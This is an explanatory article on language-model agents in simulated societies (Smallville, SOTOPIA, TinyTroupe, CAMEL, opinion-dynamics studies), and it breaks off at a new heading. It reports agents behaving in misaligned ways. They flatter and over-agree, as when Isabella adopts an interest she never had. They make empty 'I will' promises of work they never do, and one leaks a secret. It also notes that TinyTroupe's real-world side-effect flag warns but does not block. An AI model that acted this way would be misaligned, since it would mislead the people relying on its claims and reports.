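# Language-model agents in simulated societies: behaviour with speech and thought alone, and what changes when they get tools

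## How a language-model agent acts in a simulation

A language model is a program that writes a likely continuation of the text it is given. Since 2022, researchers have used such models to run simulated societies. They give each of several characters a name, an occupation and a past, use a model to choose what each one does next, and record how the group behaves. Social scientists had already been simulating societies on computers for decades. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* that the older simulations were mostly rather abstract, whereas characters built on language models can reason about their situation and talk to one another in ordinary language.

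Simulated agents can now do much more than they once could. In Smallville, a simulated village from 2023, and TinyTroupe, a Microsoft toolkit, they mainly think and talk. In Emergence World, which ran in May 2026, the agents in five simulated towns had 120 tools. Other experiments have connected agents to working email accounts and computers. The agents work in much the same way in all of these systems.

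### One turn of an agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that shows it what has happened and carries out the action it chooses. The program matters as much as the model, because the model keeps nothing between calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) builds its general scheme of agent design on this fact. The program stores anything the agent appears to remember and supplies it to the model again. *Synergistic Simulations* (2024) creates distinct characters from a single copy of a small model by changing only the list of past messages that the program supplies for each agent. For example, an agent whose list contains an apology for a quirky British accent replies "Madison, it is, old bean" when asked for the capital of Wisconsin.

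A turn starts when the program assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. *TinyTroupe* (Salem, Sim and colleagues, 2025) lists the main parts of its prompt: an introduction, directions on how to interact, further constraints, the persona and the agent's current state of mind. The persona is the description of a character (age, job, goals, temperament) that the agent is told to act as. *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* (2025) simulates travellers in Toulouse with a prompt modelled on TinyTroupe's. Each Toulouse agent's prompt includes the line "You don't know you are a simulation, you think you are an actual person."

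The program also adds memories and recent events to the prompt, but it has to select among them because a long run produces more text than a model can take in at once. By default, TinyTroupe's memory keeps the first 20 messages and the latest 100, with a notice between them that other messages were omitted, according to Microsoft's *Module tinytroupe.agent*. Concordia, the library that Vezhnevets and colleagues built at Google, searches a store of past events for those relevant to the present moment. With either method, an agent may break a promise simply because the program left it out of the prompt.

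The model then writes its reply, and the program parses it, picking out the parts it can act on. A TinyTroupe action has three fields: a type, a content and a target. For example, the type could be "TALK", the content "Good morning" and the target a neighbour's name. The type determines which handler, or piece of code, gives the action its effect. Salem and colleagues name three basic types. TALK sends a message, THINK records a thought, and DONE signals that the agent has finished for the moment. Because a model might never write DONE, Microsoft's *Module tinytroupe.agent.tiny_person* limits the number of actions that can come before it.

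Finally, the other agents observe the result. The program adds the message to the recipient's record and includes it in the recipient's next prompt, and the loop repeats for the recipient. The simulated world can restrict who receives a message. For example, TinyTroupe has a version of its world in which agents can reach only those they are linked to in a social network.

In the Concordia library, agents describe in plain English what they mean to do ("Alex makes breakfast"). Another agent, called the Game Master after the narrator in tabletop role-playing games, decides what happens and what each agent gets to see. This lets agents attempt things that nobody programmed in advance. But the Game Master relies on a language model, which, unlike ordinary code, may rule differently on the same request twice. Concordia therefore lets researchers name certain quantities, such as money, that the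 Game Master must track and check at every step.

### The action space and its four levels

An agent's action space is the set of things it can do in a given simulation. Surveys often sort action spaces by how freely the model may answer. In *From Individual to Society*, Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024) call the domain closed when researchers fix the options beforehand, as in a questionnaire, and open when the model can respond as it likes. The Concordia library can be used for both, and *Doing Things with Words* (2025) uses it with agents that choose their actions from multiple-choice lists.

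However, how freely an agent can word its actions is a poor guide to their consequences. An agent that can say anything but do nothing else can change only what others have read. Actions fall into four levels according to what they can change.

| Level | What the agent can do | What an action can change |
|---|---|---|
| Talk and thought only | Send messages to other agents; write private notes to itself | What the agents have read |
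| Simulated actions | Move, pay, vote or trade by the simulation's own rules | The recorded state of the simulation |
| Tools in a sandbox | Operate working software in a closed-off environment | Files and accounts inside that environment |
| Real-world tools | Operate live services and connected machines | Outside systems, with effects that outlast the run |

A talk action only sends a message to other agents. A thought action is text that the agent writes to itself and that the program does not show to the others. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems, and how well it does this depends on how well it is built.

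This ranking differs from the usual one in the literature, which is by sophistication. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) arranges systems in six levels according to memory, autonomy, planning and coordination. In its running example of an email inbox, a single agent that watches the mail and sends follow-ups unprompted is at Level 3, and several such agents dividing the work are at Level 4. These levels are useful for describing how a system is organised but are a poor guide to the damage it can do, since one agent with a live mailbox can do more damage than a thousand that can only converse.

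The difference between simulated actions and tools is easy to miss in a transcript. In TinyTroupe, an experimenter adds a new action by supplying a name, a description for the prompt and, optionally, a function. If there is no function, the program counts the action as processed but runs nothing, so an agent could choose SEND_CREDIT repeatedly without changing any balance. If there is a function, the action does only what the experimenter wrote. For example, agents can list the people they want at a meeting in TinyTroupe's simulated calendar, but a note in the code in Microsoft's *Module tinytroupe.tools* leaves open the question of how those people will hear of the invitation.

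In an external tool call, the model writes a structured request for a program to run a named function with given inputs, and the function belongs to software outside the simulation, such as a mail server or a bank's system. The simulation library described in Mesa-LLM's *Tools System* uses the same kind of structured function call for purely simulated actions, such as walking or changing an agent's internal state. The format of a call therefore doesn't show what it does, and finding out requires looking at the function's code.

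When a TinyTroupe agent writes a document with the simulated word processor, the toolkit can also save the text as a file on the experimenter's disk, which is a small effect outside the simulation. Microsoft's code nonetheless labels the word processor as having no real-world side effects, which is defensible because a file in an output folder does no harm. Labelling a tool as having such effects provides little protection, because the program writes a warning in capital letters to its log and then carries out the action anyway.

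Tools also differ in whether they only read information, such as an account balance, or change something, such as by transferring money. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, lets developers label tools accordingly. ToolBench's *Tool Annotations* lists four labels, which mark a tool as read-only, possibly destructive, safe to call repeatedly, or interacting with external systems. The program on the agent's side can use these labels to approve a call, ask a person first or block it. By default, a tool without the read-only label counts as one that may modify its environment, according to pub.dev's *readOnlyHint property*. The labels are hints from whoever wrote the tool, and they protect nothing unless the program acts on them. Reading can also cause harm, because a web search sends its query to somebody else's server, and an agent that looks up a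 private balance may mention it in its next message.

### One promise at four levels

Suppose that agent A holds 3 credits and tells agent B, "I will send you 1 credit."

In a simulation where agents can only talk and think, the program delivers their messages and does nothing else. If agent A's prompt says it has 3 credits and A promises one to agent B, those credits exist only as words in the prompt, and A could just as easily have promised 50. On the next turn, B may thank A for the credit, and A may claim to have 3 left or 2. If they disagree, the program has no record of the balance to settle it. Researchers can study how agents talk about paying, but they can't find out whether A would have paid.

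The simulation can also keep a ledger, which is a table of balances, and offer a PAY action that changes it. Say A starts with 3 credits and B with 0. A's promise doesn't change the ledger because it is still a talk action. If A later chooses PAY, the handler moves 1 credit from A to B, leaving them with 2 and 1. If the balances are still 3 and 0 when the run ends, the ledger shows that A broke its promise. The handler can also reject a payment of 4 credits because A has only 3. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe nearly the same case for Concordia, where the Game Master would track each agent's money and might stop agents from paying more than they have.

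When A has a tool in a sandbox, it calls the payment function of a test copy of a real service, loaded with play money. The arithmetic is the same, but A must also handle software written for another purpose, including account numbers, error messages and confirmations that fail to arrive. If A assumes a payment failed because no confirmation arrived and calls the function again, B may receive 2 credits, a mistake that a simple ledger would never have exposed.

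The value of such a test depends on how closely the copy behaves like the original. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated versions of everyday apps, compares 14 simulated tools with their originals in Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded interactions, half successful and half failed. A copy might give the wrong answer only because it lacks a user who exists in the real account. The researchers therefore reconstruct the state of the real app before each interaction and load it into the copy, so that any remaining difference comes from the tool's own logic.

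When the same function is connected to a live account, it moves real money, even though the model's text may be identical. Restarting the simulation no longer restores the balance, and a person or company outside the experiment now has a claim or a loss. The last place to stop the payment is the runtime, the program around the model that carries out or blocks the actions the model requests. It might limit the amount, for instance, or require a person's approval. Vezhnevets and colleagues had already allowed for most of this range in 2023 with Concordia, where an app can be a description in a prompt, a mock-up or a connection to the real service. A researcher can therefore give an agent's actions real consequences without changing the agent.

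### Why "talk-only" describes the whole system

Calling an agent "talk-only" because it has only talk and thought actions can mislead, since its messages can lead others to act. Suppose such an agent, A, writes to B, "Please send C 1 credit from our account," and B holds the live payment tool. If B complies, money moves because of a message from an agent with no tools. A person who reads an agent's message can also act on it by opening a banking app, believing a false rumour or giving away a password. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* classes dialogue with humans or other agents as an external action, alongside operating a robot or a website.

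A simulation is talk-only when every agent in it can only talk, think and signal that it has finished. To confirm this, one has to check every recipient of the agents' messages, including any program that reads and reacts to them. A simulation is talk-only just while it runs. Someone will read the transcript afterwards, perhaps to decide whether to launch a product, and the agents' words can then have effects like anyone else's.

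### Standing in for people, or studying the models

Some researchers build simulated societies to learn about human beings. Mou and colleagues write that studies with human participants are expensive, hard to scale and ethically sensitive, and that agents might serve as substitutes. However, Salem and colleagues observe that developers design AI assistants to be accurate, polite and comprehensive, while a convincing simulated person needs idiosyncrasies and a history. Other researchers want to know whether the models themselves cooperate, deceive or follow rules when nobody has told them to. *Doing Things with Words*, for example, examines how well models represent what others think. Haase and Pokutta note both uses when they describe scholarship on language models "as methodological tools and as objects of inquiry".

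The meaning of a result depends on whether the researcher is studying people or the model. If A never sends the credit, a researcher studying people learns something only if people in A's position would also tend to keep their money, and checking that requires evidence from actual people. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had no consensus on how to judge whether such results carry over to real life. A researcher studying the model needs no human comparison, because A's behaviour is what they want to observe.

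The persona makes the results of this second kind of study hard to interpret. The Toulouse prompt tells agents to behave realistically, which includes forgetting things and "being nasty". An agent that then keeps the credit may only be following instructions. To separate the effect of the instruction from a tendency of the model, researchers have to run the scene again with the persona changed or removed, and check whether the agent still keeps the credit.

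## 2022 to 2025: simulated people who think and talk

The first of these simulations addressed a practical problem in website design. Someone planning an online forum can test it with a few friends, but friends tend to behave well, so the test doesn't show how trolls will affect the forum after launch. In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) proposed filling the forum with invented members beforehand and having a language model write all their posts.

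### A forum full of invented members

The tool SimReddit imitates a community on the discussion site Reddit. A designer writes down the community's goal, its rules and about ten personas, such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, expands these into 1,000 personas.

To produce a post, the program picks a persona and writes a prompt containing the persona, the rules and the goal. The prompt ends just after the HTML tag that opens a Reddit headline. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of such code, so it writes a headline and closes the tag, which marks where the program should stop. The program then adds a reply with a probability of around 65%, which varies from thread to thread. It repeats this step until no reply is added or the thread has more than eight replies. About half of the replies come from a new persona and the rest from someone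 already in the conversation.

These members have a single talk action and no thought action. They retain only the current thread, so a member who loses an argument in one thread has no record of it in the next.

Changing the rules changes what the simulated people write. One persona, a bully and a troll, calls impressionist painters "a bunch of melancholic idiots". Once the designer adds the rule "be kind", the same persona says only that it doesn't like them very much. Designers can also rerun a thread from any comment. After a moderator scolds a troll, the troll apologises in one version and dares the moderator to throw him out in another.

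To test whether the posts were plausible, Park and colleagues took 50 real Reddit communities that were newer than GPT-3, so the model could not have memorized them, and regenerated each from its goal and rules. Readers then saw one real and one generated conversation and tried to pick the real one. They were wrong 41% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The readers could judge how realistic the posts sounded, but not whether the quarrels in a generated community would also break out in the real one.

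Sixteen designers also used SimReddit to plan communities of their own. One planned a forum for fun events around Pittsburgh and found generated members using it to look for sightseeing companions. Another, planning a forum on international affairs, had not thought about Russian trolls before using it. Such discoveries are useful even if the generated members don't closely resemble real people, because a designer only needs to learn that something could happen. The researchers wrote that their method does not aim to predict what will happen.

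### Smallville

A year later, most of the same researchers gave their simulated people memories. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, a village with houses, a college, a café, a bar, shops and 25 agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description, which the program split into phrases and stored as the agent's first memories. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife and son, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man.

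From then on, whatever an agent does, sees or hears goes into its memory stream, a dated list of plain-English sentences. To fill the prompt, the program scores every memory against the present situation and supplies the model with the highest scorers that fit:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency shrinks by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory forms. Cleaning up a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model produces from each text. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weight.

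If the program doesn't retrieve a memory for a day, the memory's recency score falls to 0.995²⁴, or about 89%, of its starting value. The program then rescales the scores so that the stalest memory gets 0 and the freshest gets 1, which enlarges the small differences between them. Retrieving a memory restores its full recency score, so a memory that has come up once is more likely to come up again.

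Agents judged poorly from raw memories alone. When the researchers asked Klaus, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom he often passed but hardly knew. They then added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks for three broad questions that can be answered from them. It retrieves memories for each question and has the model draw conclusions, citing the memories that support them. The conclusions go back into the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his enthusiasm for research.

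Without a plan, a model that decides each action separately will send Klaus to lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00. So each morning the model outlines the agent's day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. During the day, the program gives the model a description of what the agent can see and prompts it to decide whether the agent should continue with the plan or react.

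Reflections and plans are both thought actions, and they take up much of an agent's day. But Smallville's agents also move about and use objects, so it isn't a talk-only simulation. When an agent writes that it is making espresso for a customer, the program walks it to the counter and the model changes the coffee machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee". A server records every location and the state of every object, which turned out to matter for the best-known result.

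### News, friendships and a party

At the start of a run lasting two game days, Park and colleagues planted two pieces of news. Sam Moore was running for mayor, and Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party there. At the end, they interviewed all 25 agents. Eight, including Sam, knew about his candidacy, and 13, including Isabella, knew about the party. The researchers searched each agent's memory stream for the conversation in which it had heard the news and found that no agent had made the news up.

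Knowledge of other agents spread further than news did. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the village's 300 possible pairs. The agents made up 6 of their 453 answers about whom they knew.

Isabella invited guests to the party, gathered materials and got her friend Maria to help decorate. Maria, whose description included a crush on Klaus, asked him to come with her. Five of the 12 invited agents turned up. Three of the seven absentees cited other commitments, including a painter busy with an upcoming show. The other four told the researchers they were interested, but they had made no plan to go that day.

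In a simulation with talk alone, those four would have counted as guests. The researchers could tell interest from attendance only because the server recorded where every agent was at five o'clock. An agent goes to a party if it retrieves the invitation from memory when planning its day, but retrieval can easily miss the invitation, so the gap shouldn't be read as insincerity. For example, an agent called Tom wasn't sure that there was a party, even though he remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella there.

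Park and colleagues called the spread of news, the new relationships and the party emergent because nobody had scripted them. The user had supplied only Isabella's intention and Maria's crush. "Emergent" is a fair description of the program, since in an ordinary video game somebody would have had to write each guest's behaviour by hand. The simulation is weaker evidence about societies, because the model had learned from human writing how people talk about parties, and the village ran only once, at a cost of thousands of dollars. The researchers compared their agents to animated Disney characters, which seem alive but have no agency of their own.

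Park and colleagues also tested how believable single agents were. They interviewed agents about their memories, plans and relationships. For comparison, they collected answers from cut-down versions of each agent and from a hired writer who had watched a replay of the agent's life. They had 100 people rank the answers, then converted the rankings into scores with a rating system made for multiplayer games. The full design scored 29.89. Without reflection the score fell to 26.88, and without reflection or planning to 25.64. The hired writers scored 22.95 and agents with no access to their memories scored 21.21, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each component therefore helps. Beating the writers means less, because they were crowdworkers rather than novelists, and the researchers had to replace the work of four of them because it fell short of a basic standard.

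The agents sometimes misjudged how places are used. They walked into an occupied one-person bathroom, assuming it held several people as college bathrooms usually do, and they entered shops after closing time. Several discovered the bar and began going there for lunch. Such errors have simple fixes, such as calling the room a one-person bathroom. The agents were also too agreeable, which was a harder problem. Isabella rarely said no when others suggested additions to her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she eventually claimed an interest in English literature that was not in her description. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow users' requests politely.

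### Scoring a conversation

After Smallville showed that agents could be socially believable, *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured how well they achieve their goals when they interact. In each episode, two characters have private goals. For example, one might be selling an antique chair for $100 and hoping to get at least $90, while the other wants it for $80. GPT-4 wrote most of the material for the 90 scenarios and 40 characters with personalities, occupations and secrets, and the researchers checked it by hand.

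On each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture such as a smile, take a physical action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns. All of these options are expressed as text, though the list looks broader than TinyTroupe's. An agent that hands over $80 does so by writing a sentence, and a judge decides from the transcript whether the sale went through.

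The judge scores each agent on seven dimensions. Zhou and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 as the judge, and had people rate 200 of the episodes to check its scores. The last column of the table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ones when models played the characters. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Dimension | Range | GPT-4's average as a player | Correlation of GPT-4's judgements with people's |
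|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0 to 10 | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| Money and material gain | −5 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Relationship with the other character | −5 to 5 | 1.94 | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9.28 | 0.45 |
| Learning something new | 0 to 10 | 3.73 | 0.33 |
| Keeping to social and legal rules | −10 to 0 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | −0.14 | 0.22 |

GPT-4 was fairly good at judging whether an agent had reached its goal, but poor at judging whether it had broken a rule or revealed a secret, and on those two questions it was often more lenient than people were. Part of the reason may be that serious lapses were rare, so the judges had few cases to agree on. In one scenario, though, an agent that was supposed to persuade a close friend to confess gave away its own secret at the start of the conversation.

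These weak spots matter because of how later work has used the scores. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which calls SOTOPIA the most authoritative benchmark in its field, reports an overall score that averages all seven dimensions with equal weight, so ten points gained by reaching a goal cancel ten points lost by breaking the law to reach it.

Zhou and colleagues also put people into the 20 scenarios that GPT-4 found hardest. GPT-4 scored 4.85 on reaching its goal when it played against people, while people scored 5.95 against GPT-4 and 6.15 against each other. The transcripts show some possible reasons for the gap. As a buyer with a target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering $454, after which the price could only go up, whereas human players started at $400. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to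 suggest taking turns, while people held out for their own choice. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and habitually restated what the other person had said before answering. This was the GPT-4 of June 2023, so its scores are little guide to how well later models bargain. It is more interesting that GPT-4, like Isabella, gave up its own aims too readily.

### TinyTroupe

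Microsoft's TinyTroupe is the plainest example of the design, and it shows what researchers add when thinking and talking are not enough. Unlike Smallville, which was a village with a map, TinyTroupe needs no map. Its uses are mostly commercial. Companies could use it to test products and ideas without hiring real focus groups, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's TinyTroupe library creates AI-powered virtual focus groups for product testing*.

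A TinyTroupe agent responds to stimuli with THINK and TALK actions until it chooses DONE. Stimuli include CONVERSATION, which is what somebody has said to the agent, and THOUGHT. The experimenter can also produce stimuli by calling functions that make the agent hear or think something. The agent's private thoughts may therefore include sentences a researcher inserted, so anyone using them as evidence of the model's inclinations has to check where each one came from.

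Salem and colleagues write long personas, arguing that the model will fill in whatever a short description leaves out, and the experimenter won't know how. Oscar, a 30-year-old German architect, has an education, an employer, long-term goals and a style of speech, along with ratings on five standard personality traits (high on openness, low on neuroticism). To avoid writing hundreds of such people by hand, experimenters can have the toolkit generate them from a request for, say, a representative sample of Americans. The toolkit also has reusable persona fragments. To stage a political debate, the researchers gave some agents both a right-wing and a libertarian fragment, and gave others the opposites.

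A typical study is a survey about WanderLux, an invented travel service offering quiet, romantic beach holidays for adults. One agent, an urban planner named Natalie Reed, declined because she preferred adventurous trips closer to nature. Simulated families with children mostly declined too, while single people and childless couples liked the service, couples most of all. Salem and colleagues report this as the expected result. It shows that the agents' answers followed from their descriptions. Nobody asked real families, so it is unknown whether they would answer the same way.

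Agents don't always stay in character, so TinyTroupe has an optional check. Before an action takes effect, a language model scores it from 0 to 9 on statements such as "the next agent action adheres to the persona specification". If the score is too low, the program discards the action and requests another, including an explanation of what was wrong. In Salem and colleagues' example, an agent called Sophia Patel is about to say yes to the adult holiday. Her reply scores 6 out of 9, with the explanation that her persona is family-oriented and the holiday is for adults.

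This example shows a risk in measuring persona adherence by how well an answer matches what a language model predicts such a person would say. Some real mothers would love a week away without the children. If a check like this runs during a survey, it removes answers that the judge model rates as out of character for a mother, and the families' verdict comes out more unanimous than the agents' original answers were.

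TinyTroupe's designers call any added ability a faculty. Each faculty supplies handlers and two passages for the agent's prompt, one listing the new actions and one stating the limits on their use. One faculty lets agents use simulated tools, including a word processor. An agent called Lisa Carter uses the word processor's WRITE_DOCUMENT action to produce a consultant's report on sustainable packaging for a manufacturer hit by inflation. Documents at first had only a paragraph or two under each heading, so the toolkit makes another model call to expand them. Salem and colleagues list control of web applications, for testing, as a possible later addition.

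### Brainstorms and debates

Salem and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Groups of four or five agents brainstormed new products or debated controversial subjects. A language model scored the transcripts from 0 to 9 on how well agents stayed in character, how consistent each was with itself, how natural it sounded and how far the discussion branched out. Ideas were simply counted.

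The brainstorming groups settled on a few ideas, even though their instructions asked for as many as possible, each completely unlike the others. Other groups of talking agents do this too. The researchers responded with what they call a variety intervention. Once an agent has acted at least seven times and a language model judges that it has stopped proposing anything new, the program inserts a thought into the agent's record that it needs to come up with completely different ideas.

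The table gives scores without and then with the treatment. "Difficult customers" are agents with uncooperative personas.

| Session and treatment | In character | Self-consistency | Fluency | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorm, average customers: check and variety intervention | 6.72 → 5.81 | 7.16 → 5.00 | 7.27 → 6.75 | 3.85 → 8.28 |
| Brainstorm, difficult customers: check and variety intervention | 4.15 → 4.95 | 5.60 → 3.54 | 6.34 → 3.22 | 4.17 → 2.45 |
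| Brainstorm, difficult customers: variety intervention only | 5.34 → 4.74 | 5.47 → 4.55 | 6.45 → 6.11 | 3.96 → 9.29 |
| Debate: check only | 6.16 → 6.63 | 5.81 → 6.79 | 6.48 → 6.38 | not measured |

Among average customers, the combined treatment more than doubled the number of ideas but made the agents much less consistent, probably because the program kept interrupting them with thoughts that were not their own. The score for branching out fell from 6.63 to 6.15 even though the number of ideas rose. Salem and colleagues explain that a group producing new ideas at a steady rate isn't branching out any faster.

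The inserted thought alone took the difficult customers from about 4 ideas to more than 9. When the check was running as well, they produced fewer ideas than with no treatment, and their speech became far less natural. One plausible explanation is that the inserted thought pushed grumpy customers to be inventive, and the check then rejected their inventive remarks as out of character. The experiment didn't isolate this effect, so the explanation remains a guess.

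In the debates, which used only the check, agents stayed in character better and were more consistent. A debater with fixed political views has one position to keep to, so correcting a stray remark brings the agent back to what it said earlier. The thoughts inserted in a brainstorm instead lead agents away from what they said earlier.

The smaller differences should be read with caution. The two untreated groups of difficult customers should have scored about the same, but one scored 4.15 for staying in character and the other 5.34. That gap is larger than the effect of either treatment on the same score, even though both effects were statistically significant. The changes in the number of ideas and the drop in fluency from 6.34 to 3.22 are too large to dismiss on these grounds. All the results come from one model, which Salem and colleagues themselves consider not particularly suitable for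 simulating people.

### The flag and the warning

TinyTroupe lets a tool's author flag it as having real-world side effects, but the flag doesn't block any actions. It is off unless the author turns it on, which is the opposite of the Model Context Protocol's default. Microsoft advises that a tool with such effects "should be used with caution", but if a developer connects an agent to a live mail server and forgets to set the flag, the tool is labelled as having no real-world side effects.

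Protection therefore depends on the developer. TinyTroupe's *Responsible AI FAQ*, which Microsoft keeps in the toolkit's code repository, tells users not to let simulations control "real-world mechanisms" unless they have measures to prevent actual harm. It also tells anyone building a product on TinyTroupe to add safeguards, such as checking the output. The toolkit doesn't stop agents from playing villains, because one possible use is to test whether another AI system can handle malicious text. That is reasonable while the agents can only talk, but it becomes hazardous when somebody gives the same personas working tools.

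The documents also cover how talk has slower effects, through the people who read it. TinyTroupe's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the answer "No!" to the question of whether the outputs are fit for serious things, and requires a human to validate them fully before they affect anything real. It rules out policy and other consequential decisions as intended uses and describes the simulations as a supplement to human insight, not a replacement for it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a virtual focus group, because companies pay for focus groups to make decisions.

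### Can such agents stand in for people?

The first objection is that developers train models to be helpful, and that helpfulness keeps showing through the persona. Isabella accepted everybody's suggestions, GPT-4 offered compromises where people held out, and TinyTroupe's brainstormers agreed on a few ideas despite explicit instructions to differ. These were different models doing different tasks, but they all erred toward agreement. This is worse for a researcher than random error because running more agents doesn't average it out. A simulated town meeting might reach agreement simply because its members are language models.

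A second difficulty is that the model's training data can give agents knowledge their characters shouldn't have. In Smallville, Yuriko confused her neighbour Adam Smith with the eighteenth-century economist and described him as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Researchers now write prompts to prevent this. The Toulouse prompt in *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal transport system* tells agents to pretend not to know whatever their persona is unlikely to know. But the model still has to infer what a Toulouse commuter wouldn't know, and that inference may be no better than its idea of what Sophia Patel wants from a holiday.

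The agents may also represent some people much worse than others. Park and colleagues warned in 2023 that their agents might reproduce stereotypes and might not behave believably as members of marginalised groups, about whom the models have less data. Designers and planners often know least about these same groups, so they would be most tempted to use agents in place of real people there.

Even an unreliable simulation can be worth having for some uses. Park and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the realistic alternative to simulating a community is often no test at all. Even the experienced designers in their study usually wrote rules only after something had gone wrong. Salem and colleagues describe TinyTroupe as a toolkit for "imagination enhancement", and a simulation doesn't have to be accurate to reveal a possibility that nobody had considered.

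On the evidence from these four systems, this defence works when a researcher wants to know what could happen, but not yet when they want to know how many or how often. A designer loses very little by writing a rule against a troll who never comes. But in a survey that counts the families who would buy a holiday, the proportions are the result, and the same tendencies that make agents agreeable or stereotyped directly affect them. According to TinyTroupe's own FAQ, nobody has shown that the toolkit matches real human behaviour.

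Salem and colleagues suggest two improvements. One is to train models specifically to play people, perhaps on simulations in which the check rejected an action and obtained a better one. That could make the agents less excessively helpful, but the new model would also learn the old check's standard for what is in character. The other is to base each agent on a real person. They cite later work by Park and others that built agents from long, structured interviews and compared the agents' answers on standard psychological tests with those of the people interviewed. Neither Smallville nor the WanderLux survey included such a comparison. This approach loses some of the savings that made simulated people attractive, because someone must first find real people and interview them at length.

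## What groups of agents do when they can only talk

Smallville's Isabella and TinyTroupe's brainstormers were agreeable, which is one of several habits language models show when they talk mainly to each other. Researchers have been describing these habits since 2023, and some of the earliest examples came from a team that was only trying to get two agents to complete a task.

### Swapped roles and endless goodbyes

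*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two agents could complete a task with no person steering them. A person supplied an idea, such as a program that trades shares, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. The trader, called the AI user, gave instructions one at a time, and the programmer, called the AI assistant, answered each with a solution. Both ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Neither could run code or open a trading account, so a finished trading program was still only text in a message.

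The researchers generated 25,000 conversations about everyday tasks by pairing each of 50 assistant roles with each of 50 user roles and giving every pair 10 tasks. They describe four ways in which the conversations went wrong. Sometimes the assistant began giving instructions and the user followed them. Other assistants only repeated the instruction they had received, or replied "I will..." and never followed up. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye over and over, sometimes even after remarking that they were stuck.

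The empty promises make sense because agents in CAMEL can only write messages. An agent that says "I'll install the libraries", as a human programmer might before doing it, has no way to install them and just wastes a turn.

Li and colleagues dealt with these problems partly through the prompt, which includes the line "Never flip roles!" The assistant must also begin each reply with the word "Solution" and end it by asking for the next request. To prevent endless goodbyes, the program ends the conversation when the user writes an agreed phrase to show that the task is done. It also ends the conversation if the assistant gives an instruction, if the user gives none for three rounds, or after 40 messages.

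The pairs still produced useful work. On 100 of the tasks, people preferred the pair's solution in 76.3% of votes and a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo in 10.4%. However, the comparison is biased towards the pair, because people read a summary of the pair's solution written by GPT-4, a stronger model.

### Drift towards the model's own opinion

Social scientists have long modelled opinions as numbers, with each simulated person moving their number towards those of the people they talk to. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, proposed using language-model agents instead. Ko and Geiping (2026) note in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that these agents were strongly biased towards agreeing on what science has established. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that the agents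 split into camps only when the researchers prompted them with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe.

This is reassuring if the agents are meant to inform people, but a problem if they are meant to simulate them. Real people often go on believing false things after talking to better-informed neighbours, and a simulation whose agents give up false beliefs too easily can't help explain why.

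Agents also drift on political questions, where there may be no established answer. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) staged debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a third agent called Default, whose opinions they took to be the model's own. They repeatedly asked the agents to rate their views from 0 to 10. With GPT-3.5, when the Default agent leaned towards one side, the partisan on the other side tended to give up much of its position. Agents drifted towards the model's own views even when the Default agent did not take part, so the drift must come at least partly from the model that plays the partisans, and not only from two agents arguing against one.

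A standard formula from the older research helps explain how this can happen. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a person's opinion after each round of discussion is:

new opinion = (1 − s) × average opinion of the others + s × anchor

Here s measures stubbornness from 0 to 1, and the anchor is the person's starting opinion. Suppose two people start at 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and s is 0.25 for both. They settle at about 4.86 and 5.14. Under this formula, nobody can end up outside the group's starting range of opinions.

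*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* instead estimates each agent's anchor from the course of the discussion. In some model families the anchor matches the agent's starting opinion, and the agents stay within the starting range. In others the anchor differs from the starting opinion, and the group can move outside that range. If the two agents above both had an anchor of 8, they would eventually reach 8, although neither started above 6. A smaller s would only slow this down.

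If every participant in a simulated town meeting runs on the same model, and that model biases them all toward the same opinion, the discussion can end at that opinion whatever views the personas started with.

### Populations that agree on names

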